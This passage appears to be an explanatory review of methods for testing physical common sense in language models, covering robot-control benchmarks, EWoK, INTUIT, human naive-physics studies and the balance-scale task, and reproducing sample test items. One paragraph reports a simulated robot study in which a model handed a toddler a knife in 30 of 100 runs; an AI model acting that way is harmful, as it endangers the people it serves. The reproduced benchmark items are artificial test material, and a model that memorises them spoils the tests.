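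InPhyRe is good evidence that a correct answer about a video can come entirely from the surrounding text. It is weaker evidence about physical common sense, because a system that sticks to real physics after three odd videos may still have it. One scenario does obey the real laws, and it tests the familiar confusion of size with mass. A large, light object hits a small, much heavier one and bounces off. The question states which object has more mass. Qwen2-VL got 15% of these questions right even with the worded examples, apparently because it treated the larger object as the heavier one. GPT-4.1 Mini got 90%.

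### What text does carry

Defenders of text probes can reply that text contains a good deal of information about the physical world, including the typical colors of objects and some evidence of their sizes. A reader who learns that trophies go into suitcases and suitcases go into cars can work out that trophies are smaller than cars without having seen any of the three.

A system that learns in this way knows how things compare. It may not know how big a suitcase is, and it couldn't pick one out in a shop. Bender and Koller would say that it lacks the meaning of "suitcase", and by their definition they'd be right. But many questions of physical common sense, such as whether the trophy fits, are about how things compare. A text-only system could get such questions right for the same reasons a person does.

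### Language models at the controls

Another reply is that general-purpose models now act on physical things. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler gave four of them control of the steering, accelerator and brakes of a real Toyota Corolla on a fixed course marked with cones, with a person ready to brake. Each model got up to three attempts in one continuous chat, so it could learn from its mistakes. GPT-6 Astra got 49% of the way on its first attempt and finished on its second. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 9%, 10% and then 45%. Grok 4.6 never got past 11%, and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at 6% all three times.

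GPT-6 Astra could not have relied on stored sentences to decide when to turn the wheel on that course. It had to connect what the camera showed with what the car would do next, which the octopus cannot do. But it took 5 minutes and 22 seconds to cover about 135 meters, roughly a third of walking pace, and it had already driven half of the course. Following cones also involves very little of what people mean by physical common sense, because the model didn't have to judge whether anything would fit, tip over, spill or break.

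In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of these 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

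GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts at the dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Any of these models can explain in words how to load a dishwasher. The failures may therefore reflect difficulty gripping plates with three fingers more than ignorance of where plates go. The successes are just as hard to interpret, since playing a given melody takes accurate key presses but little insight into objects.

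Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, found that scores depended as much on the robot's body and the controls as on the model. When models directly steered the hand of a simulated robot arm, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. They did far better when they supervised a separate program already trained to move the arm. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports that GPT-6 Astra picked the right object in 90% of trials when it worked from camera images. It managed only 25% on an easier version of the task when it had to choose ready-made movements from text descriptions, so the text test understated its ability.

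Written answers more often overstate a model's physical understanding than understate it. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, a failure that the written answers gave no sign of. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate doesn't show how often such failures would happen in ordinary use.

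A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes a case that illustrates the difference between knowing and doing. A model in a robot simulation recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers added a hint to hold it by the handles, the model lifted it steadily with both hands. The report concludes that the model lacked physical common sense. It is equally possible that the model would have said "by the handles" if asked how to hold the pot, but that nothing in the task prompted it to consider this.

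These robot results don't refute Bender and Koller, because the models all learned from images as well as text. But they do weaken a broader pessimism about how well language models can deal with the physical world. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) places two general language models at the top of its robot-control ranking, ahead of every system built specially for robots. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, however.

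Robot tests are usually impractical for an early system. A BabyLM has no camera and cannot follow instructions, so having it control a humanoid robot would show nothing about what it had learned. The tester has to rely on written questions. If the model passes, she can conclude that it handles relations between described objects, such as which of two things is larger or whether a rope can push, but not that it would recognize a rope.

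## The view that a probe must be a controlled experiment

Testers sometimes have only written questions to work with. Cognitive scientists who study infants and animals have even less, because their subjects cannot explain their answers, so they have learned to distrust any single impressive response. Some of these researchers now test AI systems in the same way. They compare responses in two conditions that differ in only one fact, chosen so that a subject with the ability would respond to the difference and a subject without it would not.

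### Why a right answer needs a comparison

The standard warning is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that answered sums by tapping a hoof and was usually right. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared questioners who knew the answer with questioners who didn't. Hans did well only with the first group, because he was watching for small movements they made unintentionally when he reached the right number of taps. Harder sums would not have revealed this, since the questioner would still have known the answers.

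Renée Baillargeon used the same logic in the 1980s with infants a few months old. They looked longer at a screen that seemed to swing backward through a box behind it than at a screen that stopped at the box. They might just have liked bigger swings, but other infants saw the same two movements with no box in the way and showed no such preference, so the box had to be the reason.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with older attempts to teach apes language. It explains that a control condition lets researchers rule out a null hypothesis, the ordinary explanation that they suspect is inadequate but have to take seriously. For a probe of physical common sense, the null hypothesis is usually that the system responds to the wording of the question rather than to the situation it describes.

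In a 2025 talk at the NeurIPS conference, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell urged AI researchers to adopt these methods. The abstract, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, points out that AI systems have beaten people on many tests of humanlike abilities but still have trouble with real tasks that need the same abilities. It attributes this partly to the neglect of sound experimental protocols. Her written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, credits the psychologist Michael Frank with the comparison to babies and animals. According to *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Frank wants researchers to proceed in small, careful steps, while Anna Ivanova stresses controlled designs and construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

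Controls are meant to prevent mistakes in both directions. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) asks researchers to rule out alternative explanations, so that they don't overstate what a system can do, and to allow for the system's constraints, so that they don't understate it.

Levesque's schemas already came in pairs, but he gave a system only one version of each, picked at random, and counted right answers. In a controlled experiment the system has to take both versions, because the result is the difference between its responses to them.

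### Ali and the piano

Ivanova and her colleagues built this comparison into EWoK, which they introduced in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (2024). Each item has two contexts and two target sentences. One item goes like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| Context 1 ($C_1$) | The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left. |
| Context 2 ($C_2$) | The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right. |
| Target 1 ($T_1$) | The piano is right of Ali. |
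| Target 2 ($T_2$) | The piano is left of Ali. |

Suppose Ali starts facing north, so the piano is to the north. After a left turn, Ali faces west and the piano is on the right. The first target therefore goes with the first context, and the second target with the second.

The tester puts each target after each context and reads off four probabilities. The model gets the whole item right if

$$P(T_1 \mid C_1) > P(T_1 \mid C_2) \quad \text{and} \quad P(T_2 \mid C_2) > P(T_2 \mid C_1)$$

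Each comparison uses the same target sentence in two contexts, so a general preference for one target can't decide the outcome. It could under the more obvious method, which is to take one context and see which target the model prefers. A model that found "left of Ali" ten times as likely as "right of Ali" in every context would choose "left" both times and be right half the time, even though it ignored Ali's turn. Under EWoK's rule, the same model would score zero, because its probability for each target is the same after both contexts.

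The algebra is short. Split the log probability of a target into a part $b$ that depends only on the target and a part $a$ that the context contributes:

$$\log P(T \mid C) = b(T) + a(T, C)$$

$$\log P(T_1 \mid C_1) - \log P(T_1 \mid C_2) = a(T_1, C_1) - a(T_1, C_2)$$

The term $b(T_1)$ cancels out. A target's length, rare words and general oddness are all part of $b$, so they can't help or hurt the model.

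The remaining effect, that of the context, can still come from word association. Language models tend to repeat recent words. A model that did only this would assign a higher probability to "left of Ali" after "turns left" and would get both comparisons wrong. A model with the opposite tendency, in which "left" makes "right" more likely, would get both right without representing what turning does.

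A tester could catch the second model by moving the piano behind Ali. Now a left turn puts the piano on Ali's left. If the word "left" in the context simply raises the probability of "right of Ali" by some fixed amount, the model passes when the piano is in front and fails when it is behind. To pass both, it has to combine where the piano was with which way Ali turned. (It could also have memorized all four combinations, but few people write them down.)

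### From Ali to 4,374 items

Ivanova and colleagues wrote their items as templates, with slots for the people, objects and places, so testers can produce new versions with the same structure. The main set has 4,374 items in 11 domains. Seven domains cover the inanimate world: physical interactions, physical dynamics, physical relations, material dynamics, material properties, spatial relations and quantities. The other four cover social interactions, social properties, social relations and the properties of agents.

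The experiment tested 20 models with downloadable weights, from 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, and included a norming study of 12,480 measurements, in which people judged the same material. The human judgments serve as a check on the items as well as a standard for the models. For example, "right of Ali" could mean Ali's right or the right as seen by an observer, and if readers disagreed about which, the item would be unusable.

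Every model did worse than people, and scores varied widely across domains. The models did best on social interactions and social properties and worst on physical and spatial relations. This is roughly what you would expect from reporting bias, since people write a lot about who helped whom and very little about where objects are in relation to them.

The models' scores also correlated with surface features of the items. This is less damaging than it sounds, but it shows the limits of the design. Crossing the contexts with the targets controls for how likely each target is in general, but not for associations between particular words in the context and particular words in the target.

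All 20 models date from May 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date for large systems. The leading commercial models are also hard to test this way, because EWoK's rule requires probabilities that their makers often withhold.

### Where small models stand on EWoK

EWoK is now a standard test for early systems. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), it is part of the official evaluation for the 2026 BabyLM Challenge, a competition for models trained on little data. The organizers also added the English part of Global PIQA as a hidden task, which they announced shortly before the deadline so that nobody could prepare for it.

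The French model stayed at chance on EWoK, where any score from 47.9% to 52.1% on the 2,200 items is compatible with guessing. Wikipedia text chosen to suit EWoK, facts from a dictionary, and relevant passages alongside each question all failed as forms of help. *Right Tool, Right Job* concludes that no tool for world knowledge exists at 125 million parameters and 100 million words, and that help given while the model is answering cannot replace size or data.

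That is a strong conclusion to draw from one model, but the measurement is fairly precise. A true accuracy much above 53% would be hard to reconcile with the model's best score of 51%. EWoK's rule also protects against the rare words that spoiled this model's translated language test, because the same sentence appears on both sides of the comparison.

Some people who train small models give the test little weight. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports EWoK only as a supplementary result, partly because it appears noisier than the tests of grammar and word properties that the paper relies on. When most scores are within a point or two of chance, the ranking of models mostly reflects luck.

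Vocabulary is one possible cause of a low score that a tester can rule out. *Baby Scale* (2026), which trains models on the language that individual children hear, keeps a test example only if every word piece in it occurs at least once in the training data. This excludes questions about pianos if "piano" never appears in that data, though a single occurrence would still teach a model little about pianos.

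Researchers can also test a model on EWoK repeatedly during training to see when world knowledge appears and what appears with it. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) does this in a study of phrases such as "let alone". A sentence like "She can't lift the chair, let alone the piano" makes sense only to someone who knows that pianos are heavier than chairs. The researchers therefore expected models that do well on EWoK to do well on these sentences too.

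### An ornament, put down or dropped

EWoK's items are two or three bare sentences. *INTUIT* (INtuitive Theory Use and Inference Test), by Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, uses short stories, each with a question and four possible answers. The researchers wrote 24 story templates by hand, without help from a language model, and a program called VIGNET turns each template into many versions.

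In one story, somebody either gently places or drops an object, such as a glass ornament, and the system has to predict what happens to it. The rest of the story and the four possible answers are the same in both versions, and the ornament is equally fragile in each. As with Levesque's special word, a system that ignores the difference between "placed" and "dropped" cannot average more than 50% over the two versions.

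VIGNET also varies a piece of filler text. At level 0 the filler is a clue, stating that the ornament was very fragile. There is no filler at level 2, and at level 3 it is a distraction, such as the narrator thinking "I must remember to buy a new saucepan". Someone who reaches the answer by inference should find the story easier with the clue and harder with the distraction. People's scores followed this pattern, rising about 5 percentage points with the clue and falling about 2 with the distraction. If a system's score didn't change at all, the tester would have reason to question how it was reaching its answers.

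Other changes are random. The ornament may become a china teacup, and the names and places change, so each set of questions is new and less likely to have appeared in a system's training data. Each template has 12 questions per story, four levels of filler and five sets of names and objects, which gives 240 versions, or 5,760 across the 24 templates.

### Checking what the question takes for granted

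Half of those 12 questions, which Prunty and colleagues call prerequisite questions, are about something other than the main inference. One kind tests comprehension (which object did the story mention?) and another tests background knowledge (which of these objects are fragile?). The third kind can't be answered from the story (what date is Andrew's birthday?), so the system should choose "There is not enough information to know". All the prerequisite questions include that option, so a system can also choose it when it shouldn't.

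These questions help explain both failures and successes. If a system predicts that the dropped ornament will survive and also fails to identify glass as fragile, its mistake may have nothing to do with falling. If it predicts the breakage but fails to identify glass as fragile, it probably based that prediction on something else.

Prunty and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, released in 2024 and the first half of 2025, and 147 people recruited online. In the table, "admits ignorance" is the rate at which a model chose "not enough information" when that was the right answer, minus the rate at which it did so when that was the wrong answer. The last two columns give accuracies derived from the researchers' statistical analysis for stories with one inference and no filler. In the control version, nothing much happens; for example, somebody puts the ornament down.

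| | Comprehension | Knowledge | Admits ignorance | Control version | Inference version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 59% | 0.82 | 84% | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 75% | 0.63 | 77% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 67% | 0.76 | 74% | 75% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 77% | 0.57 | 75% | 74% |
| People | – | – | – | 86% | 84% |

A plain average would rank GPT-4o mini a few points below GPT-4.1 mini, but separate scores for the control and inference stories show that the two models have different problems. GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-4.1 mini on the control stories, then lost 14 points when the story required an inference. GPT-4.1 mini did no worse on the inference stories than on the controls, so whatever made it score below people affected both.

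All four models fell further behind people when a story depended on what an object does or is for. The gap widened by 13 points for GPT-4o, 25 for GPT-4o mini, 10 for GPT-4.1 mini and 14 for o3-mini. Stories about what an object is made of, or where it is, did not consistently widen the gap. The models also had trouble with people's intentions but were relatively good at feelings. OpenAI has long since replaced all of these models, so the weakness on object function describes its older systems, but it is a good thing to test for in a new one.

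GPT-4o had the best scores on the main questions but by far the worst on the prerequisite questions about background knowledge. Prunty and colleagues say that a strong main score with weak prerequisite scores may indicate a validity problem. GPT-4o may have answered the main questions without using the facts they were supposed to depend on. It may also have been too cautious, choosing "not enough information" when it could have answered, although its high score for admitting ignorance limits how much this could explain. Or some of the knowledge questions may be bad. The researchers could have checked by giving those questions to people, but they didn't because they assumed adults would find them too easy.

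### Two inferences at once

In some stories the system has to make a second inference, usually about a person. The ornament may or may not be valuable, which strongly affects how its owner feels but has no effect on whether it breaks. That gives four possible outcomes (broken or intact, with the owner upset or indifferent), and each of the four answers fits exactly one.

People found these stories hard. By the same kind of estimate, they scored 70% on the control version and 52% when they had to make both inferences. Guessing gives 25%. GPT-4o did at least as well, with 82% and 55%, but its advantage was mostly on the control version, which required no inference. GPT-4o mini fell to 30%, barely above chance, on the version that required only the second inference.

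People fail this test nearly half the time even though everyone knows what happens to dropped glass, so it isn't measuring only common sense. Prunty and colleagues suspect that readers missed small details that decide the answer, such as whether someone was watching or looking away, which a person in the room would notice without trying. Part of the difference between people's and models' scores therefore comes from how carefully they read, and models may be better at that. When GPT-4o ties with people on a story like this, it may have reasoned about as well as they did, or it may have reasoned worse but read more carefully.

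INTUIT's designers think people might score higher with pictures or video. They are wary of testing models that way, because a model might fail only because it couldn't recognize objects or operate an interface, not because it lacked common sense. Models are good at multiple-choice questions in text, so the designers argue that INTUIT probably gives an upper bound on what models can do. That is a reasonable guess about the models of 2025, but it doesn't always hold. GPT-6 Astra has picked out objects for a robot far better from camera images than from written descriptions.

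Written tests also have irrelevant features that can affect a model's score. In a follow-up experiment, Prunty and colleagues added double spaces, spelling mistakes and stray capitals to the stories. None of these changes affects what happens to the ornament, and a person would ignore most of them. At the highest level, GPT-4o lost about 1 point from the spaces, 6 from the spelling and 5 from the capitals. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini lost 11 points more than GPT-4o from the capitals.

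### Is a narrow test worth having?

Critics can fairly complain that this much control produces very small results. A system that passes the ornament story has shown only that it can distinguish dropping from putting down, in a few sentences, when the possible outcomes are listed for it. People in a kitchen have no such list and must notice that the glass is near the edge before anyone asks.

The experimenters reply that they keep the tests narrow on purpose. If a broad test mixes reading, memory, physics and social judgment, nobody can trace its score to a cause. With a narrow test, a tester who sees GPT-4o mini drop 14 points knows where to look for the cause. Testers can get breadth by running many narrow tests, which is why both EWoK and INTUIT use templates and label each item with the knowledge it needs. The same reasoning leads to scoring a system by how much more often it gives an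 answer when the fact that justifies it is present.

A second complaint, which is harder to answer, is that word association may be enough to pass both versions, as with the rope and the pole. "Dropped" and "broke" often occur together in text, and so do "glass" and "broke". A system that added up these two associations would correctly expect a dropped glass to break, and a dropped rubber ball or a glass that someone put down to survive. The piano is a better test in this respect, because it is sometimes in front of Ali and sometimes behind, so adding up associations cannot give the right answer every time.

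Prunty and colleagues accept that their stories may contain unintended cues. They plan to move some of the stories to places where the usual outcome doesn't follow, such as the International Space Station. An ornament that an astronaut lets go of there doesn't fall, so a system that relies on the words that usually appear with "dropped" will wrongly say that it hits the floor and breaks.

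## The view that reasoning and pattern matching differ only in degree

Testers who use controls want to know whether a system worked out its answer or matched the question to something familiar. They usually assume that people work answers out. Some psychologists think people also answer most everyday questions by matching, so a machine that does the same may not be doing anything very different from what people do.

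Nearly everyone knows that whether a number is even depends only on its last digit. Yet in work published in 2013 by Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, people were slow to judge that a number like 798 is even, and often called it odd. Many who got it right still said that 798 is "less even" than 400. They knew the rule, but the 7 and the 9 affected their answers anyway.

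On this view, the whole situation brings an answer to mind, including details that shouldn't matter. Strict reasoning would ignore those details. For example, if you know that a city north of you is still to the north after you turn around, you should conclude the same about a painting north of you. People and machines can both fail to do this, and they vary in how much of a situation can change before their answers go wrong.

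### Coffee, stew and a stove

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on 433 short questions modeled on EWoK. Each question has a blank and two possible ways to fill it, so guessing gets 50% right on average. In some questions the blank is an outcome, and in others it is a cause, such as whether Ali bumped the lamp or the glass before the glass broke.

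People averaged only 71%. The table gives their accuracy in eight of the eleven categories, with an example of each.

| What the category tests | Example | People |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | Ali pours water into an empty cup. Is the cup wet or dry? | 92% |
| An action leaves an object's state alone | An empty glass is on the table and Ali fills the sink. Is the glass wet or dry? | 79% |
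| An action changes a position | Ali tilts one side of a seesaw down. Does the other side go up or down? | 88% |
| An action leaves a position alone | Ali, behind a statue, turns around. Is Ali now behind it or in front of it? | 70% |
| Front, back, left and right, distant things | Ali faces away from Chicago and turns 180 degrees. Is Chicago in front or behind? | 75% |
| Front, back, left and right, nearby things | A painting is on Ali's left and Ali turns left. Is it in front or behind? | 67% |
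| Compass directions, distant things | Chicago is north of Ali, who turns around. Is it now north or south? | 64% |
| Compass directions, nearby things | A box is east of Ali, who turns around. Is it now east or west? | 58% |

People and models both did worse when the action had no effect on the thing the question was about. Google's Gemma 4 12B, which has 12 billion parameters, matched people best. It averaged only 61%, but the categories that were hard for people were mostly hard for it too (the correlation was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match). The match was looser within categories.

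Changing one word was sometimes enough to produce an error. If soup is on the stove and Ali turns the stove on, people and models both answer that the soup gets warmer, but many still give that answer when the soup is on the table. Both are very good at identifying where Ali must have been if Ali pushed on a wagon and it moved. But if Ali is sitting in the wagon and pushes on it, both tend to answer, wrongly, that it moves.

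Studdiford and Lupyan checked whether people's mistakes were just carelessness. They gave a second group of 70 people another try at questions they had got wrong, mixed in with later ones. A wrong first answer multiplied the odds of a wrong second answer by almost four, and people also wrote justifications for their mistakes. Some online participants might have secretly used a language model, which would make people look more like models than they are, but the researchers found no separate cluster of participants who answered like a model. Results for single questions are less certain than the averages, because each person answered 55 of the 433 questions, which gives about 18 answers per question.

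In a follow-up, Studdiford and Lupyan asked people whether coffee on a table gets warmer or colder when Ali turns on the stove, and 79% correctly chose "colder". When only the object was changed, from coffee to a stew, fewer than 1% chose "colder".

The other 99% may not have been wrong about heat. Someone who reads about a stew and then a stove will assume that the narrator mentioned the stove for a reason, and that Ali is about to heat the stew. Few people would put a mug of coffee on a stove. The retest doesn't rule this out, because people will probably read the story the same way the second time. A tester could add "The stew stays on the table" and see whether people change their answers, just as "stands still" made it clear that Ann didn't walk over to her sledge.

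This objection only partly weakens the view, because filling in a story from what people usually do with stew is a good example of matching it to a familiar situation. The objection mostly shows that some of the "errors" were sensible readings of a vague question. It works less well for the compass questions, where no ordinary story would put a box to the west instead of the east because somebody turned around.

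### Looking inside the model

Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the parts of Gemma 4 12B that made it answer like a person, focusing on its attention heads, which carry information between the words of a text. For each question, they wrote three versions that changed the right answer by replacing a relation, such as "north" with "south", and three that kept the right answer but replaced an object, such as a painting with a mountain.

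They then ran the original question with one head's output replaced by its output from a changed version, and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between the two answers. Some heads mattered more when the relation changed and others when the object changed, so the model had picked up both kinds of information.

Switching off the attention heads most sensitive to objects quickly made the model's answers less like people's. Switching off those most sensitive to relations had less effect than switching off heads at random. Results were similar across the 15 open models that best matched people. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that these models resemble people because they match patterns.

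That is reasonable evidence about the models, though the object-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where any damage affects everything computed afterward. This may account for some of the difference. The experiment is only indirect evidence about people, since it switched off heads only in the models. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can also represent a situation abstractly, and that someone who gets the painting wrong can stop, think again and see the mistake.

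### A ball leaves a curved tube

Evidence that people misjudge simple physical situations is much older than language models. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* describes a 1980 experiment by the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues. They showed 47 students, all but 15 of whom had taken a physics course, diagrams of balls moving along curved paths and asked where each ball would go once nothing forced it to curve. The ball always goes straight ahead, because it turns inside a tube only while the wall pushes it sideways. But 33% of the students drew a path that kept curving after a C-shaped tube, and 51% did so after a spiral one.

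McCloskey thought that such people hold a mistaken theory of motion, in which the tube gives the ball a tendency to curve that lasts for a while. This resembles the medieval idea of impetus. Cooke and Breedin found little evidence that such a theory plays a significant role. In their two experiments, the paths people chose and their explanations both depended on how the problem was displayed and how they had to answer. Someone applying a fixed theory, even a wrong one, should be more consistent.

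People also do better with familiar objects. They usually predict the path of water leaving a coiled garden hose correctly because they have seen it happen, although the physics is the same as for the ball. In *Curvilinear Impetus Bias*, Dye (2013) attributes the error about the ball to a general rule of thumb that favors the regularities of motion in nature. Such a rule would often work. A dog running around a bend, for example, may well keep turning.

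These numbers don't apply directly to everyone. After lessons on force and motion, 214 students at American universities answered a similar tube question and drew curved paths less often than people in the earlier studies. People can learn the right answer, though many adults evidently manage without knowing it.

### How well do you understand a zipper?

People also overrate how well they understand everyday objects. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor describe how the illusion was measured in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024). Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that depended on knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's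 explanation. Then they rated their understanding again.

Their ratings fell, by about half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.49) in two of the original studies. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals.

Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* raises the possibility that some of the drop in ratings is regression to the mean. People who rated themselves very high at first would tend to give more average ratings later, whether or not they had explained anything. But this can't easily explain why ratings of facts and procedures hardly fell. In Wilson's experiment, a second round a week later also produced a bigger drop than the first, which is hard to attribute to chance.

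The illusion probably arises partly because people confuse using a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker, and who wants to know what to press, not how short-range radio works. A person can likewise use zippers for decades without knowing that the slider forces the teeth together at an angle.

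So a tester should be careful about asking for mechanisms. "What happens to the two sides of a jacket when you pull the zipper up?" tests common sense, but "How does the slider join the teeth?" probably doesn't, since most people would do badly on it. A bad explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model can't predict what will happen. A good explanation doesn't prove much either, as PhysiCo's drawings of gravity showed.

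### What the view changes in a probe

If reasoning and pattern matching differ only in degree, a tester can measure how far a system's right answers extend instead of asking whether it reasons. She might start with Ann's rope and sledge, then swap the rope for a chain or a strip of cloth. Next she could reword the question, and finally change the situation so that Ann is trying to push a boat away from a dock with a line of linked paper clips. A system that has only memorized a remark about string will probably fail early. One that is still right about the paper clips has learned something more general about limp things.

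Treating reasoning as a matter of degree suits early systems, because it replaces a single pass or fail with the range of cases a system gets right, which can grow during training. An early snapshot might be right only about ropes and string, and a later one about chains as well.

The view also changes which errors count. People are right about nine times in ten on questions like the one about pouring water into a cup, so a model that calls the cup dry has made a mistake that needs explaining. But a model that says the stew gets warmer has given the same answer as nearly everyone, and counting that against it while assuming that people have common sense holds the model to a stricter standard. To avoid this, the tester needs people's answers to the same questions, because an average for the whole test doesn't show which errors are common.

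Excusing an error because people make it too changes only what we can infer from it about the system's abilities. A machine that works in a kitchen still has to know which pots are on the stove, no matter how many people would get the written question wrong.

### The same score for different reasons

Critics of the view reply that two systems can make the same number of mistakes for unrelated reasons. Suppose a person and a model each get 71 of 100 questions right. If their errors are independent, they will both miss about 8 of the same questions (0.29 × 0.29 × 100). If the same things mislead them, they could both miss as many as 29. Their scores would be the same in either case, so the tester has to compare which questions each got wrong.

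In Studdiford and Lupyan's results, models with scores closer to people's did not always make more similar errors. Gemma 4 31B scored about the same as people, but the smaller Gemma 4 12B, which scored ten points below people, matched their errors more closely. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above people, and both matched human errors less closely because they avoided many of them. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, still wrote more on the questions that people found harder.

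Studdiford and Lupyan suspect these stronger models have learned to match patterns in ways that fit the task better, rather than switched to a more abstract kind of reasoning. They could not examine the models' internal workings, so this is a guess. Someone who thinks reasoning differs in kind from pattern matching could say the stronger models have begun to reason, and the scores alone wouldn't show who was right.

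Scores on the curved-tube problem can also mislead when we compare learners at different stages. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) gave the problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, while school-age children made more mistakes. But four-year-olds probably don't understand motion in the same way as college students, and children probably don't lose their understanding when they start school. Similarly, a model's score could dip during training without the model losing an ability, and an early right answer may not have the same cause as a later one.

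People and models can make the same error for different reasons. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* reports that people were more accurate when they had to catch a real ball as it came out of the tube than when they had to predict its path. Someone who draws the wrong path may therefore still put a hand in the right place. A tester can't give a BabyLM a ball to catch, but she can also ask it about water from the garden hose. If it is right about the water and wrong about the ball, its errors look like a person's. If it says that both will curve, the fact that people also get the ball wrong does little to excuse its answers.

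## Which questions make a system work out what would happen

The ball and the garden hose are worth asking about together because a person and a system that only matches words would probably answer differently. Designers can check any question this way before using it, by listing the ways a system could answer, including those that involve no thought about the situation, and working out what answer each would give. The question is worth keeping only if the answers differ.

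"Which is more likely to break if you drop it, a wine glass or a pillow?" fails this check, because word association leads to the same answer as imagining the fall. A single question doesn't have to rule out every other method, as long as each of those methods fails on at least one question in the set.

### What a child's mistakes reveal

The psychologist Robert Siegler applied this rule to children in 1976. He used a beam on a pivot, with evenly spaced pegs along both arms and equally heavy weights on the pegs. A pin held the beam still, and the child had to say what would happen if it were removed. The right answer comes from multiplying the number of weights on each side by their distance from the pivot. The side with the larger product goes down, and if the products are equal, the beam balances.

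*Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007) describes four rules that Siegler thought children might use. Under Rule I, a child only counts weights. Under Rule II, she also looks at distance, but only when the numbers of weights are equal. Under Rule III, she always considers both and guesses when they point to different sides. Under Rule IV, she multiplies weight by distance. Siegler chose six kinds of problem on which these rules give different results. In the table, "4 at 2" means four weights on the second peg from the pivot. A guess is right a third of the time because there are three possible answers.

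| Kind of problem | Left | Right | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything equal | 3 at 2 | 3 at 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only weight differs | 4 at 2 | 2 at 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only distance differs | 3 at 1 | 3 at 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conflict, heavier side falls | 4 at 2 | 2 at 3 | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Conflict, farther side falls | 3 at 1 | 2 at 4 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
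| Conflict, beam balances | 4 at 1 | 2 at 2 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Average | | | 50% | 67% | 67% | 100% |

Rules II and III produce the same average score, so only the pattern of errors can distinguish them. A child who moves from Rule II to Rule III has learned that distance always matters, yet she gets worse at problems where the heavier side falls. A model's score could dip during training for the same reason.

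Some problems can't show whether a system has worked out what would happen. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* describes a type in which the side with more weights also has them farther from the fulcrum, so anyone who looks at only weight or only distance gets it right.

The design rule can only protect against rival methods that somebody has thought of, and Siegler's list of rules was incomplete. Later studies found that many children aged 11 and older trade weight off against distance, for example by adding the two numbers instead of multiplying them. Adding gives the right answer to five of the six problems in the table. A better problem for detecting it has four weights on the first peg on the left and two on the third peg on the right. A child who only counts weights says the left side falls, one who adds (5 and 5) says the beam balances, and one who multiplies (4 and 6) correctly says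 the right side falls.

Siegler inferred the rules from children's predictions, not their explanations. Jansen and colleagues note that interviews can underestimate children, whose language may lag behind their thinking. With a language model, the danger is usually overestimating its understanding, but predictions are the safer evidence for both.

### Five families of questions

The table applies the design rule to five areas of physical common sense. The teapot question comes from a published study described below, and the others are new examples. Each edit changes the question so that the fluent but wrong answer becomes correct.

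| Family | Question | Fluent wrong answer | Why text favors it | Edit that reverses the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, containment and materials | Lena lines a colander with a plastic bag, holds it over the sink and pours in a cup of water. Is the water in the colander or the sink? | The sink | In most texts, colanders drain things | "plastic bag" becomes "string bag" |
| Mechanisms with linked parts | Five gears mesh in a row. The first turns clockwise. Which way does the fifth turn? | Counterclockwise | Texts about gears stress that meshed gears turn opposite ways | "fifth" becomes "fourth" |
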